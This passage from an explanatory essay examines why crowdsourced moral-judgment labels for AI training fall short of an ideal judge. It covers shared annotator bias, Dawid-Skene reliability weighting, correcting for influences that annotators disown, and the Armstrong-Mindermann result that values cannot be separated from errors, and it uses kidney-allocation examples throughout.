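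0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

on either explanation. The votes therefore favor neither. If the manager thought beforehand that there was a one in four chance of a shared bias, she should still think so after a million votes.

In the table's example, she could identify the biased cases by their 60–40 splits, because every ordinary case splits about 70 to 30. But real cases vary in difficulty, so a close split may just mean that a case is hard.

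Having other people review the labels has the same problem. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyzed a process in which one reviewer after another says whether an existing label is correct. Suppose reviewers normally approve 70 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones, but a shared bias makes them approve a particular wrong label 70 percent of the time. A program that treats the reviews as independent evidence multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 7/3 for each approval and by 3/7 for each rejection. If it starts at even odds, seven approvals and three rejections raise them to about 30 to 1, or 97 percent confidence. Yang and colleagues prove that the program's confidence in the wrong label approaches certainty as reviews continue.

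A program that allows for bias is less prone to overconfidence. If it starts with even odds on the label and a 20 percent chance of bias, its confidence settles at 80 percent, no matter how many reviews it receives. But that 80 percent comes entirely from the starting assumptions.

Yang and colleagues show that asking someone for a fresh label, instead of an opinion on the old one, can separate the two explanations if the bias distorts the two tasks to different degrees. Their program must be given those degrees in advance. They tried it on FEVER, a collection of factual claims, where a final arbiter can look up evidence. A kidney project could check B's diagnosis the same way, but it could not look up how many years of waiting outweigh a year of life.

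### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives careless and careful annotators equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to weight them differently without knowing the correct answers. They were originally trying to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

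Each annotator gets a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often she gives each answer when each answer is true. One annotator might call 90 percent of wrong acts wrong, but also 30 percent of acceptable ones. Nobody knows these figures at the start, so the usual procedure estimates them and the right answers in turn:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional right answer.
2. Compare each annotator's verdicts with the provisional answers to fill in her table.
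3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each answer is on each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

If two answers are equally common and an annotator is right with probability r whichever one is correct, her vote gets the weight ln(r / (1 − r)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90 percent of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60 percent of the time, so one 90 percent annotator can outvote five 60 percent annotators.

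This often works well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that, with three simulated annotators per item, it recovered 88.7 percent of the right labels, compared with 85.4 percent for a majority vote. Its lead grew to nearly nine percentage points when the annotators made different kinds of mistakes on different categories. But *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) shows that it doesn't always help, because under some conditions a simple majority is already the best possible rule.

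The method assumes that annotators behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. A shared bias violates the second assumption, and the method can then mistake unreliable annotators for reliable ones and vice versa.

Suppose a kidney nurse joins a panel with four people who know little medicine. They judge a long series of pairs of patients. On a fifth of the pairs, the right choice turns on a medical fact that the other four have wrong. Everyone also slips one time in ten. The nurse is right 90 percent of the time, and each of the others is right

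0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74 percent of the time. But the provisional answers mostly follow the four. The procedure ends up rating each of them at about 90 percent and the nurse at 74, so her vote counts for less than half of each of theirs. More cases would not help. If we treat the four people's mistake as the truth, the votes fit the model perfectly, so a statistician who checked the fit would find nothing wrong.

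A project could grade annotators against their own later judgment instead of the consensus. Chew and colleagues compared the two standards in data from four annotators, who labeled how one sentence bears on another and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same people reviewed the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When an error meant a departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. When it meant a label that the same annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. The first figure is inflated because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotators' own labels. Still, the annotators seem to have stood by their reading of unclear sentences even when others read them differently.

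Under the second standard, the nurse would keep her high rating. So would the other four, until somebody told them the medical fact.

### Removing influences that people disown

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal in *How AI Can AID Bioethics* also relies on people's own standards, but applies them to what influences a verdict. People say which features of a case should not affect their judgment. Researchers then estimate how much those features do affect it and calculate what the verdict would be without them.

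An invented annotator shows how this could work for kidneys. Her choices suggest that each extra year of life adds 0.1 to a patient's score, each year on the waiting list adds 0.3, and belonging to her own race adds 0.8. She says that race should not count. Patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B and is of her race, while B has waited three years longer. A's lead is

0.5 − 0.9 + 0.8 = 0.4

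which gives her about a 60 percent chance of choosing A, by the same formula that the kidney studies used. Without the 0.8, A is 0.4 behind, and her chance of choosing A falls to 40 percent. The corrected verdict is B.

Unlike a vote, this can remove a bias just as well when every annotator shares it, provided they all disown it.

The estimate has to be accurate, however. If researchers leave race out of the model, they could mistake its influence for that of something else. For example, if patients of the annotator's race had usually waited less, she would appear to care less about waiting than she does. Researchers therefore need to record race and vary it independently of everything else, and they can do this only for influences they have thought of.

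They also need to know why a feature matters to an annotator. In the invented case, Ana held B's drinking against him only because she was wrong about the cause of his illness. Another annotator might do so because she believes heavy drinkers deserve less help, whatever made them ill. Both would show a negative weight on drinking, but only Ana would disown hers if she knew the diagnosis. Keswani and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, likewise conclude that choices alone don't show whether a change of verdict comes from reflection or fatigue.

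People also disown different influences on their judgments. Nearly everyone in the kidney interviews disowned race, but they disagreed about obesity. This method also can't correct for a preference that someone openly endorses, such as the belief that her own group should come first.

### Lung scans and ethics committees

A system that reads lung scans can become better than the radiologists who trained it. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) explain in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* that the system's training data include early scans in which radiologists saw no cancer but later information showed it was there. The system can therefore learn signs the radiologists missed.

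The three Oxford philosophers were commenting on a program by Lukas Meier and colleagues that learned from ethics committees' verdicts on clinical cases. Those verdicts can't be checked against anything like a later diagnosis. The philosophers argue that such a program could at best match the committees. The objection applies equally to a model of crowdworkers' verdicts, and to Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method if the remaining influences are mistaken.

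"Match but not exceed" is a little too strong. Suppose a committee follows a sound rule but misapplies it in one case in five. A program that learned the rule from many of the committee's verdicts could apply it without error, and so be right more often than the committee. If the rule were unsound, however, the program could not discover that from the verdicts.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest several replies. A program could combine the verdicts of many committees, which would reduce the effect of any one committee's failings but not of failings the committees share. Their more interesting suggestion is to train on huge numbers of ordinary people's judgments about short, simple cases. People can take in a simple case properly, but they tend to lose track in a long clinical history, and their intuitions change with whichever aspect they are thinking about. A program that had learned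 how people weigh harm, consent and fairness one or two at a time could combine all of them at once, making up for people's failure to be what Firth calls omnipercipient.

This is the best reply, because it explains how a program could improve on the people who trained it without being given the right answers. It depends on two things that the verdicts don't establish. The simple judgments have to be sound, and Demaree-Cotton and colleagues would first test whether wording or other irrelevant details sway them. The weights also have to carry over to harder cases. A trade-off that is right in an easy case may be wrong in a hard one, whereas a tumor looks much the same in a new patient. Most people accept short-term pain for an adult who will very probably survive an operation, but it is much less clear what that implies for Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents and doctors disagreed about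 treatment that had a tiny chance of improving his life to an acceptable level.

### Values and errors in the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that without further assumptions, no amount of observation can separate what people really value from the mistakes they make. This holds even for an observer who can predict everything a person will do.

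They describe a person by two things, a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which turns her values into behavior and includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any values whatsoever, some planner connects the two. If someone always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer, both of these descriptions fit her perfectly:

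- She values long waits and always picks the patient who fits her values *best*.
- She values short waits and always picks the patient who fits her values *worst*.

The second description is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. By that measure, the second description is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both parts. They also show that a third description, in which she values nothing and just follows a fixed set of habits, is among the simplest possible.

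A realistic description would have to be longer, because it would say how strong each of her biases is, in which situations, and how they interact. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument that it would be longer, but the claim is plausible. If they are right, preferring simpler descriptions makes us less likely to choose the true one.

To get anywhere, researchers have to assume something that behavior can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Researchers already use several:

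- People tend to choose what they value more. The formula in the kidney studies builds this in, and it rules out the absurd description. But it also treats every consistent mistake as a value, so Ana would appear to care about drinking.
- People have a particular bias of a known form, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This works for biases that researchers have already identified.
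- People are mostly right about which of their choices were mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method needs something like this. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. To reconcile this with the theorem, they conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

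A labeling project can assume, without controversy, that annotators aren't systematically choosing the opposite of what they value. Assumptions about which of their preferences are biases are more contested and harder to settle. If an annotator favors patients her own age even when the years of life at stake are equal, researchers still have to decide whether that is a bias or part of her values, and she may not know which it is.

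### Predicting an ideal judge

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, conclude that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system's decisions are morally correct. In their view, researchers who try assume, usually without argument, that there are objective moral facts. They would rather researchers say what values a system follows and whose values they are.

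Someone who accepts the ideal judge theory can reply that there is a correct verdict, but then needs a way to find out what it is. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski points out that it can be very hard to imagine how a judge who knows everything would respond.

Kawall replies that we can predict how an ideal judge would react without being like her, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. Our predictions need only be reliable, since few philosophers now require certainty for knowledge of any kind. We can make them more reliable by gathering facts and letting other people point out our biases.

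Kawall also sees no reason to take seriously the idea that an ideal judge's view of a white lie might depend on something that would never occur to us, such as the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. The best-informed and most compassionate people we know of don't consider such things relevant. His example is Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York during the Great Depression. If people like her treat poverty as important and distant weather as irrelevant, an ideal judge probably would too.

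Kawall grants that some cases are beyond our ability to judge, because they depend on hidden motives or consequences that nobody could foresee. He says a person in such a case can be justified in acting as she did even if the act was wrong. The same distinction applies to annotators. Ana's verdict was reasonable given what she read, but the dataset records only the verdict.

His defense is convincing for ordinary cases, since we don't need an answer key to know that an ideal judge would object to torture. It is less useful to someone who runs a labeling project. Kawall argues that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it, so her judgments can be reliable even if she can't demonstrate that they are. But someone who wants to state what share of a project's labels are correct does have to demonstrate their reliability. Choosing moral exemplars also takes moral judgment.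 People who admire Dorothy Day already think that poverty matters, and the slaveholders Ben-Moshe describes would have chosen different exemplars.

### Three groups of gaps

The gaps between annotators and an ideal judge fall into three groups, according to what a project needs in order to remove them.

| What the project needs | Gaps | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Better design or more verdicts | Slips and distraction; influence of the previous case; no way to answer "equal"; a personal stake; facts that somebody knows are missing | Larger panels, random order, better forms, annotators with nothing to gain, fuller descriptions |
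| An agreed standard of distortion | Favoring one's own race or group; different verdicts on equivalent wordings or matched cases | Estimate the influence and remove it, or show people both versions |
| A moral premise | Years of life against time on the waiting list; whether luck affects blame; whether anger at cruelty distorts a verdict; a bias that everyone shares and nobody disowns | None that uses only the verdicts |

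Some familiar remedies correct less than they seem to. Averaging reduces much of the instability that appears when people judge the same case twice. But if a person wavers because the case is close, averaging gives only her usual answer, which may be wrong. Asking annotators to justify their judgments did little to reduce the effect of self-interest, so projects do better to recruit people who have no stake in the outcome. Reweighting a skewed pool of annotators takes only arithmetic, but someone has to decide which population's views the labels should represent, and that is partly a moral question.

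Balancing two wordings has a similar limit. If a project gave each version of the disease case to half of a panel like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers, about 56 percent would choose the gamble. That figure wouldn't depend on which wording the project picked, but balancing gives no reason to think it is correct. The project also has to accept that the wordings are equivalent before it balances them, which is why the gap belongs in the second group.

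A gap that is impossible to correct can also become correctable. Nobody could correct Ana's false belief until somebody learned B's diagnosis, and then adding one sentence to the description would have been enough. Moral mistakes can become correctable too, but more slowly. If researchers had surveyed only slaveholders, they would have found no standard by which ignoring the slaves' interests was a distortion. To correct those verdicts, they would have had to start from the premise that the slaves' interests counted.
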